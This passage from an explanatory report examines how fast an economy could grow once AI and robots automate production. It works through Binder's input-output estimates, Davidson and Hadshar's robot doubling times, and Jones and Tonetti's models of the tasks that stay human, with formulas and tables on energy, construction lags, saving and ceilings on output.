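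Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and some 1,500 billion are still recoverable. Building an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building one five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. An economy that doubled every year would use up the world's recoverable oil in two or three years unless it switched to something else. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight or ten times its present size, and coal could last longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

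Replacing fossil fuels slows growth considerably. In a calculation that includes the cost of robots and computing but leaves out lags and consumption, Binder finds that the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if the economy runs on nuclear power, and to 0.45 if it runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Both rates are based on costs projected for 2030; at 2023 costs, the solar rate is 0.37. The solar rates may be too high, because a solar economy would need more than four hours of storage to get through the night, as well as transmission lines that the calculation leaves out.

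Solar power is slow to expand because it needs so much capital before it produces any electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that today's solar plants take about 1.57 years to produce as much electricity as it takes to build them, counting the whole supply chain. An economy that relies on them can't grow faster than 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, even if everything else is free. The corresponding time for iron and steel is less than three weeks.

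This makes the third row of the results table look optimistic. Binder doubled the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas to account for both poorer deposits and the move to renewable energy. That lowered the rate only to 0.70, but his separate calculations for fully electrified economies give 0.45 to 0.50.

### Construction lags

The two-industry economy had no construction lag, so new equipment went to work the moment it was made. Suppose instead that capital K produces new capital at rate *a*, but that each addition takes L years to come into use. Then

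K′(t) = aK(t − L)

The left side is how fast capital is growing now, and the right side depends on how much capital there was L years ago. If capital grows steadily, K is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this in gives

ge^(gt) = ae^(g(t − L))

and dividing both sides by e^(gt) leaves

g = ae^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a lag reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. With *a* = 0.8 and a lag of one year, a first guess of g = 0.8 makes the right side only 0.36. The two sides match at g = 0.49. The lag lengthens the doubling time from a little over ten months to 17 months.

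Binder's full calculation also multiplies the amount needed of each kind of capital by e^(gL). A one-year lag slows growth less there than in this example because it applies to buildings but not machines. He assumes the average lag is about half the construction time, since builders commit some materials at the start and others just before opening. The six-month lag for buildings in the results table therefore corresponds to a year of construction.

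Lags matter more as an economy becomes more productive. If capital in the example became ten times as productive, so that *a* was 8, a one-year lag would limit growth to about 1.6 a year, only a little over three times the earlier rate. Beyond some point, an economy gains more from shortening the lag than from making capital more productive.

### How much people consume

Binder's last step uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. Its formula is

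g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the maximum growth rate, which is also the return on investment. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year it is delayed, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Setting ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5 reproduces Binder's results to within rounding. With r = 0.59, these values give a growth rate of about 0.33.

"Ordinary" saving in this sense is far more than people save today. Growing at 0.32 when the maximum is 0.59 means investing more than half of the available surplus. The model predicts this much saving because returns on investment would be so high, but no society has faced such returns, so the prediction is untested.

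Competition could push saving higher still. Suppose two countries start out the same size, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be more than twice as large after two years. Binder argues that governments and companies would therefore reinvest most of what their machines produced. But people who feared a war or a disaster might prefer to consume more while they could.

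The results table never combines ordinary saving with a full switch away from fossil fuels, but the two formulas above give a rough estimate. The rate for solar power starts at 0.45. An average lag of 0.3 years lowers it to about 0.40, and ordinary saving then lowers it to about 0.20. That economy doubles every three and a half years and grows by 22% a year, which is about seven times today's pace but below the 30% that counts as explosive. So the case for explosive growth with 2017 methods depends on longer working hours, cheaper clean energy, continued use of fossil fuels, or unusually high saving.

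### Redesigned production

American firms chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Firms in an automated economy would have good reason to choose different methods, and Binder expects the economy to grow considerably faster as a result. The simplest change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems. If construction times matched the shortest achieved today, this change would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

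Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. It makes sense today to build a machine that lasts 30 years, but in an economy that doubles every year, that machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock long before it wore out. Factories could also use more labour and less machinery if robots and computing cost about 8% of a human wage, as Binder estimates. Together with better management, these changes bring the rate to about 1.3.

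Binder then looked at older production methods. The maximum growth rate calculated from US data has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker but also capital per unit of output. If labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice. He identified 97 goods comparable across the decades and let the model use the cheapest method from any of five years. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a maximum growth rate of about 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range for redesigned production is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

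These figures are much less reliable than the earlier ones. The AI model Claude estimated how far each kind of equipment could be made lighter, and no measurements support its numbers. Binder also didn't recalculate the effects of resource depletion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* indicates that energy could cancel much of the gain. An economy without the equipment that only people need could grow at 1.15 a year before lags, but at only 0.48 if it ran on today's solar panels.

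### Robot doubling times

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar took a different approach in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough. They asked how long it would take to double the number of robots, counting any machine that does physical work as a robot. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them, while other systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs.

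This looks too high. Twice as many workers with the same machines won't make twice as many goods, and the same shortage of machines would limit all three gains. Binder also allows far less for better management. He assumes AI could close about a third of the gap between average and leading plants, which would raise productivity by 10–20%.

In the second stage, robots run factories that make more robots and factories. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares what American manufacturers produce with the capital they use. In 2022 they added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling in about two years. Round-the-clock work and better management by AI might bring this down to a year or less. Unlike Binder's tables, this comparison leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers.

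The second method starts with a $100,000 robot that works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive per hour. It does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for the cost of new factories, which today's robot prices spread over many years. This lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering shortens it again to about a year. They give this method less weight, and elsewhere in the note they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

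The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Both calculations also depend on how much American industry produces with its existing capital.

The doubling time would then shorten as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries that Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after output doubles one to ten times, and they think one to five doublings is likely for robots. If costs halve every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the whole series would take six years. It would take ten years if costs halved every five doublings, and two years if they halved every doubling.

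The doubling time would have to stop shrinking well before it reached zero. Davidson and Hadshar looked to biology for a limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Since both animals are complex enough to have brains, Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that complex machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. The third stage of their industrial explosion is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts. Smaller objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their volume and so can take in materials faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

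Rats and flies are weak evidence for this. They grow by eating food that other organisms have already made, and they produce only more of themselves. A machine economy has to start from rock and sunlight and make many different things. The lag equation suggests another difficulty. If materials take a week to come into use, capital would have to produce nearly 90 times its own value each day for the economy to double daily.

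In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates the physical limits for energy in more detail. He designed a solar power system to be as light as possible and to last one year instead of 25, with panels more like plastic sheeting than glass. In about ten days, it would produce as much energy as it took to build, even counting storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. Once he includes the factories and the time needed to move materials, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The estimate is also a poor guide to chips and robots, which have longer supply chains and could well take longer to double.

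### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that input-output tables treat production as a set of fixed recipes, and a recipe that works at today's scale might fail once the machinery industry has grown many times over. The method has had some successes. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy was changing far more slowly than the one Binder describes. In his fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

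Averages may also hide shortages, because each industry in the table combines many products and the capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries. If a specialised machine takes years to make and has no substitute, the calculation will miss the delay. However, firms can usually find substitutes when something becomes expensive, which fixed recipes don't allow. So the assumption of fixed recipes probably makes growth look too slow in the long run and too easy at the start.

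Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. He counts imported goods as if American industries made them, which is reasonable if the whole world is growing, since the world can't import anything. A single country could grow faster by buying machines from others, or more slowly if it lost access to a crucial import. As a check, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France with plants used as they are now, excluding two countries with unreliable data. The rate for the United States is 0.54 on these less detailed data, compared with 0.61 in the main results. China, the largest manufacturer, isn't included.

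Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Only the industries that make machines, materials, energy and buildings have to be fully automated, so the calculation holds even if people still want human doctors or babysitters. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks in those industries would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. This assumes that people can switch to the remaining tasks easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links can hold back growth for much longer.

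Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder's discussion of his results with Fin Moorhouse, fairly commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The maximum growth rate assumes that machines can do all the work and that their owners keep reinvesting. It does not predict when full automation will happen, and it applies only after the economy has shifted towards making machines, which Binder expects to take several years.

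## How long would it take to get there from today's economy?

An economy can double every year only if most of its output helps to make more machines, metals, buildings and energy. Most American output goes to consumers. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, primary metals are 6.7% of output, compared with 0.6% today, and electronics are 6.4%, compared with 1.1%. Machinery production would have to grow the most, doubling about four times even if total output stayed the same. Investors can move money from restaurants to steel in a day, but they can't use restaurant equipment to make steel. Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more years to double again.

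### Growth from a small automated sector

In Binder's simplest model, investors build a group of factories that run without people and make more factories of the same kind. Let K be the capital of this automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at the maximum growth rate g. The rest of the economy, whose yearly output Y stays constant, also sends it a share s of that output each year:

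K′ = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY. Putting kY on the left side and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

Here are the results for g = 0.6 a year and k = 3, which are round numbers close to the American figures.

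| Share of output sent to the automated sector | gk/s | Years until output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13.8 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 180 | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 12.5 |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that an industrial explosion would take about five years to match the whole American economy if 13% of US output were invested in it each year, and about twelve years if 0.1% were. The higher share is roughly what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing. The lower share is about $30 billion a year, so in this model a fairly small group of investors could start the explosion.

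The share matters so little because the sector soon depends mainly on its own production, which overtakes what it receives from outside after 0.693/g years, or 14 months at g = 0.6, whatever the share. Cutting the share to a tenth of its value adds at most 3.8 years to the wait. The growth rate matters more. With a share of 13%, halving g to 0.3 lengthens the wait from 4.5 years to 6.9, and doubling it to 1.2 shortens the wait to 2.8.

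The formula combines a growth rate of 0.6 a year with a capital-to-output ratio of 3, which is too high for that rate. The ratio of 3 describes today's economy, in which houses and offices tie up a lot of capital. Capital that grows by 0.6 of its value each year must produce at least that much, so its ratio can't be above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With that ratio, output doubles after 3.6 years. The 4.5 years is better understood as the time until the automated sector has as much capital as the whole economy does now.

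A more serious problem is that the model is too optimistic in assuming investors can always buy, at today's prices, what the automated sector needs. They couldn't spend 13% of output on machines when machinery is only 1.1% of output and existing firms need much of it. Binder expects them to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would then rise at first, and idle factories would reopen. Factory employment might rise during the boom.

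### A planner for 71 industries

To include these shortages, *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry. It imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a factory idle but can't run it beyond its capacity. For each kind of good, the planner also has to respect this limit:

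new capital ≤ output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out capital − consumption

The model keeps consumption of every good at its present level, so nobody becomes poorer or richer. It also holds net exports fixed and assumes industries keep using their 2017 methods, with robots and AI in place of workers. Because the detailed tables made the calculation too slow, Binder used a version with 71 industries instead of 398. With plants running day and night, this lowers the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.79 to 0.71.

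The planner needs a goal, but the choice makes little difference. A result called the turnpike theorem explains why. On a long journey, a driver should usually head for the motorway first, even if it's out of the way. In the same way, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should first build the fastest-growing mix of industries, and turn to shoes only near the end.

A made-up machine industry shows why the first doubling is the slowest. Suppose it owns $100 of machines that don't wear out, and makes $100 of new machines a year. Other industries need $90 of these to keep going, so the machine industry can keep only $10 and starts out growing at 10% a year. The other industries still need only $90 as the machine industry grows, so once it makes $200 a year, it can keep $110 and grow at 55%. Its first doubling takes 2.4 years, its second takes just over a year and its third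 takes ten months.

Binder finds the same pattern for utilities, the industry that supplies electricity, gas and water. He uses utilities to represent the size of the whole economy because everything else needs energy.

| Utilities output | Free labour | With the cost of robots and computing | The same, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
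| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metals double within months in this model, because they start small and the planner can use most of their output for expansion. Utilities grow the slowest of the important industries. They are already a large part of the economy, and homes and businesses use most of their output, so there is little to redirect. Power stations also need a lot of capital per dollar of electricity.

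Running plants day and night saves nearly two years because a modest rise in output can greatly increase what is left for growth. If longer hours raised the machine industry's output from $100 to $125, and $90 still went to other uses, the industry would have $35 left to expand itself instead of $10. The cost of robots hardly matters by comparison. In the model, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, and making them is never the main difficulty.

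These times leave out the extra capital needed for poorer mineral deposits and for replacing fossil fuels. The omission matters more here than for the maximum growth rate, because energy is already the slowest part of the change. An economy that built solar plants instead of burning more gas would take longer to reach its first doubling.

### Construction lags, saving and old equipment

In the calculations so far, new capital starts producing as soon as the planner pays for it. Binder then adds a construction lag and a limit on how much of the economy's output the planner may invest. The table gives his results for plants running day and night.

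| Most that can be invested | Average lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling takes another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of GDP | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

A one-year lag delays the first doubling by about three years because the change takes several rounds of building, and each round has to wait for the one before. Machine makers first make machines for themselves, then for metal and construction firms, which then build the power stations. Binder finds that the delay grows roughly in proportion to the lag. If that continued, an average lag of two years, which corresponds to projects that take about four years to build, would delay the first doubling until about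 year nine. He considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for a robot economy, but that assumes robots build much faster than people usually do now.

Higher saving speeds up the transition only until investment reaches about 70% of output, because beyond that the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Without a limit on saving, the planner invests 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Binder says no real economy would hold consumption down for so long.

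He calls 30% a conservative figure, but it is high for the United States, where private investment is about 18% of GDP. Even at the height of the Second World War, the US government spent only about 40% of GDP on the war. If investment is limited to 20% of GDP, the first doubling takes nearly six years, not counting any lag. Returns on investment would be far higher than today's, so people may well save more. But they would have to start while output was still close to its present level, when saving more means consuming less.

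Salvaging old buildings and equipment saves little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets. In one version of the model, the planner can demolish some of them and recover part of the materials, but this brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even if almost everything is recoverable. People are still using most of these assets, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

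*The AI Industrial Explosion* also models what happens if people postpone buying durable goods such as cars, as Americans had to in 1942. It finds a negligible effect because it counts these goods as less than 2% of consumption. Official statistics put them at about a tenth of consumer spending. That figure includes imports and retailers' margins, but postponing these purchases could still free more factory capacity than the model suggests.

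### Investors without a planner

The planner starts building power stations on the first day because they will be needed in the third year. An electricity company would do the same only if it believed a forecast that its sales were about to double after decades of slow growth. Around 1970, American utilities ordered many nuclear reactors because they expected demand to keep doubling every decade, and they cancelled more than a hundred of them when it didn't.

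Economists have studied the effects of such delays mostly in ordinary business cycles. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), modelled an economy in which each investment project takes a year to finish and uses a quarter of its resources every three months. Firms must choose their capital a year ahead, without knowing how productive it will be. Kydland and Prescott cited a survey in which the average project took 21 months from the decision to invest until completion, which is longer than construction alone.

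Binder's lag works much the same way, but his planner already knows what the economy will need when each project opens. Firms that wait for orders before building will open their plants late, and their customers will wait as well. If this happened in every generation of factories, poor foresight would lower the growth rate as well as delay the start.

Uncertainty also gives investors a reason to wait. Suppose a power station costs $1 billion. There is a 60% chance that the boom lasts and the station is worth $1.6 billion, and a 40% chance that the boom ends and the station is worth $0.5 billion. Building now yields an average profit of $160 million. An investor who waits a year to find out, and builds only if the boom lasts, makes an average of $360 million before subtracting the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs more than $200 million in lost earnings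 and interest.

By the same reasoning, a robot that pays for itself in six weeks is worth buying today even if its price will halve by next year. So investors would probably hesitate most over power stations and other assets that take decades to pay for themselves, and energy is already the industry that holds back the first doubling. A government could remove much of the risk by promising to buy the electricity, as the US government promised to buy aircraft in wartime.

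Firms also pay more per unit of capacity when they expand quickly. They have to train more people at once, interrupt production and use less experienced suppliers. Economists call these adjustment costs, and often assume that a firm with capital K that invests I has to pay

I + (φ/2)(I²/K)

where φ measures how disruptive expansion is. If φ is 2, a firm that expands by 10% a year pays 10% more for its new capital, and one that expands by 60% pays 60% more. Now suppose an economy could grow at 0.6 a year without adjustment costs. With them, its growth rate g has to satisfy g(1 + g) = 0.6, which gives 0.42. The doubling time rises from 14 months to 20.

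This is only an illustration, because estimates of φ vary by more than a factor of ten and come from firms that were growing far more slowly. AI might also reduce adjustment costs, since much of the disruption comes from planning and training. Some measured adjustment costs may also reflect construction delays, which Binder has already counted.

Adjustment costs matter more when one kind of capital is useless without another. *A Bottleneck Capital Model of Development* (Rappaport, 2001) presents a growth model based on this combination. In an industrial explosion, power stations could be the bottleneck. If they are costly to build quickly, new factories will stand idle for lack of electricity, and investors who expect this will build fewer factories.

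### Other assumptions

The planner also has access from the first day to robots that can do every job, at $30,000 each. Humanoid robots now mostly cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and firms make them in small numbers. Binder acknowledges that investors may be slow to respond at first and that early construction may take longer while robot builders are learning. He also points out that the economy will probably have moved towards automation and capital goods before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

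The model also leaves out permits and other regulation. A planner with foresight could apply for permits years ahead, so permits would delay only the start. Firms that applied only after seeing demand would have to wait for permits every time they built a new plant.

Assuming fixed trade rules out machine tool imports, which could speed up the change in a single country. The United States may also be a poor guide to the world's starting point. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he would expect somewhat faster growth in China, though he couldn't find reliable data. China also makes far more steel and machinery than the United States, so it should have less to rebuild.

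Averaging over broad industries probably makes the change look easier than it would be, because it counts a tractor factory as capacity for making machine tools. In reality, toolmakers would have to expand from a much smaller base.

Binder argues that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when explosive growth will begin. But the speed of impact takeoff depends on how long AI's effects take to grow once they begin, and a few years of delay would make up most of that time.

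### Human workers directed by AI

The planner can expand only by building, but output could also rise before most of the robots exist if AI made human workers more productive. According to Forethought's summary of Davidson and Hadshar's note, the tenfold gain they estimate could come within a few years, though the evidence for each of the three factors in that estimate is thin.

The estimate of a twofold gain from better work is based on differences between workers today. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. Davidson and Hadshar also cite two studies of output within firms, which imply that exceptional workers, about one in 700, produce 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average. They assume AI could bring nearly everyone to at least this level. Some of the gap must come from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Wages also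 vary with the local cost of living and how unpleasant the job is. On an assembly line, a faster worker still has to wait for the next part.

The threefold gain comes from differences between firms. Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on how much productivity varies to calculate that a firm two standard deviations above the average produces 1.7 to 3.7 times as much. They used three standard deviations for workers, but only two for firms because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. Equipment may still explain part of the smaller gap, and so may better staff, whom they have already counted in the gain from better work. In an appendix on robot factories, they describe a combined sixfold gain from better workers and better firms as aggressive, and use a factor of two to four instead.

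For the last factor, they say that moving office workers to manual jobs could easily double output, but they cite no study. This is most plausible in factories that run a single shift, where the new workers could use the same machines at night. As a rough check, switching from present hours to day-and-night operation raises the maximum growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* by about 40%, so longer hours alone would give much less than a doubling.

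A standard production formula, in which output is proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour, shows how much the shortage of machines matters. If the number of workers doubles and each does twice as much, L rises fourfold, but with the same machines output rises to only 2.3 times its original level. Adding Binder's estimate of 10–20% for better management brings this to between 2.5 and 2.8 times. Even with the full threefold gain from better firms instead, output would be about seven times its original level.

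People would also have to accept constant monitoring at work, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the gains might mean less freedom. Office workers might refuse manual jobs while they could live on savings or other support.

Still, even a small gain could shorten the wait a lot if it reached the industries that make machines. Suppose AI raised the made-up machine industry's output by half, so that $100 of machines made $150 of new ones each year. If other industries still took $90, the machine industry could keep $60 instead of $10, and its stock of machines would double in ten months instead of 2.4 years. Power stations would take longer, and less time would be saved if people consumed some of the extra output.

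## What do growth models say when some work is not automated?

The planner in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has robots that can do every job from the first day. If people still have to do 5% of the work, because machines can't do it or because customers want a person, total output in the standard economic model has a ceiling, however good the machines become at the other 95%. But the ceiling may be far above today's output, and the economy could grow very fast before reaching it.

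### The ceiling

Economists usually model automation by treating production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper emphasised that the remaining human tasks could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

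How much the human tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is 0.5, output follows a simple rule:

1/Y = h/H + (1 − h)/M

Here h is the share of tasks that people still do. H is how much of each human task gets done, M is how much of each automated task gets done, and Y is total output. H, M and Y all equal 1 today.

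If machines can do an unlimited amount of their tasks, the last term disappears. With h at 5% and no workers switching tasks, 1/Y is 0.05, so output reaches 20 times today's level. Similarly, if a commute takes 57 minutes by train and three minutes on foot, even an infinitely fast train would make the journey only 20 times as fast.

But automation also frees 95% of workers. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour, so H rises to 20 and output to 400 times today's level. If people still do 30% of tasks, output can reach at most 3.3 times today's level without this reallocation and 11 times with it.

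| Tasks that stay human | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, all move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 11 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put and (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) if they all move.

The ceilings for workers who move are somewhat too high because the calculation assumes that people do every task today, when only about 60% of American income goes to labour. If the remaining human tasks account for 5% of costs now, moving everyone to them multiplies the labour available for those tasks by 12 rather than 20, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 is 240. The calculation also assumes that workers who move are as good at the remaining work as the people who already do it.

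The choice of elasticity matters even more. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, reasoning that the elasticity between capital and labour must be higher than the one between tasks, since firms can also respond to cheap machines by automating more. Most estimates of the capital–labour elasticity are between 0.3 and 0.7. But some estimates that compare occupations are above 1, and at 1 or more there is no ceiling. All these estimates come from fairly small price changes, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which most tasks cost almost nothing.

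### Baumol's cost disease

In the example, the human tasks start at 5% of spending. If workers stay in their current tasks, that share rises to half by the time output reaches ten times today's level, because everything else has become much cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

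The cost disease also reduces measured growth, because national accounts weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If automated goods make up 20% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, they add 10 percentage points to growth. If their share falls to 5%, the same increase adds only 2.5 points.

Computers have followed this pattern. Jones notes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as the model predicts for an elasticity below 1. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which may well have pushed the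 share up again.

### When the ceiling starts to matter

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast an economy can grow while output is far below it. The table applies the rule with an elasticity of 0.5 to an economy in which the output of every automated task doubles each year and workers do not change tasks.

| Year | Total output, 5% human | Growth that year | Total output, 30% human | Growth that year |
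|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1.5 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 83% | 2.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 70% | 2.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 54% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 37% | 3.1 | 7% |
| 6 | 15.4 | 23% | 3.2 | 4% |

Explosive growth, meaning at least 30% a year, lasts five years if 5% of tasks stay human and two years if 30% do. If all the displaced workers moved to the human tasks at the start, it would last nine years in the first case and four in the second. An economy with a few permanent weak links could therefore go through a rapid impact takeoff before slowing down.

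The example favours fast growth by assuming that machines take over 95% or 70% of tasks all at once and that their output can double every year. Output can double that fast only if the industries that make machines, materials and energy need almost no human labour. If the remaining 5% of tasks includes installing transformers or repairing steel mills, growth will slow much sooner.

### What automation has contributed so far

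Machines have taken over tasks gradually in the past, and Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much American growth depended on it. They begin by showing that the switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that point it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and people mostly don't. This gives

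productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus anything else that raises productivity on all tasks. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the 3.6 points by capital's share and adding baseline growth gives about 1.2% a year, the productivity growth in official statistics. Jones and Tonetti point out that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than one was in 1950.

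Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no tasks beyond those they did in 1950. At least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. After that, better machines would have added almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened in individual industries if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1987. Car manufacturing would have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth, retail and software about half, and computer manufacturing 20%.

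These figures depend on how many tasks machines did in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated pace, the minimum gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which is too small to support the conclusion. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity. Freezing automation still removes at least 57% of growth at an elasticity of 0.1, and more than 100% at 0.5.

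The numbers have also changed between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, freezing automation removed essentially all productivity growth. The March draft, which has the 87% figure, is still marked as preliminary. Both drafts assume that engineers would have kept improving the old machines at the same pace, but they might have improved them faster if there were no new tasks to automate.

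The historical result suggests that AI would not produce large gains just by becoming extremely good at a fixed set of tasks. For example, software makes up about 2% of American output, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. But the result also suggests that growth could be much faster if AI kept taking over new tasks, since most past growth came from automating new tasks.

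### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to project growth. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They summarise the strength of this feedback in one number, which is roughly

(improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the result is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3% a year, and σ at 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year gives almost exactly 1. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, at about 4% a year, the result would be about 2.

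By this measure, the American economy has been close to the threshold for explosive growth, but crossing it might not change much for a long time. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year now to only 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, growth then becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy.

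Jones and Tonetti also compared a version in which machines eventually take over every task with one in which 3% of tasks stay human forever. If the historical pattern continues, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the last few tasks matter much sooner, because they determine whether growth explodes before 2060.

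The automation rate is probably the weakest point of these projections. Jones and Tonetti take it from the past, when engineers had to design each new kind of machine for its own task. An AI that could learn most office jobs within a few years would automate faster than the computer industry ever did. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones present the work, makes this the main complaint in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040, while the March draft has just under 10%, so the projection may have changed again.

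### Thinking and physical work

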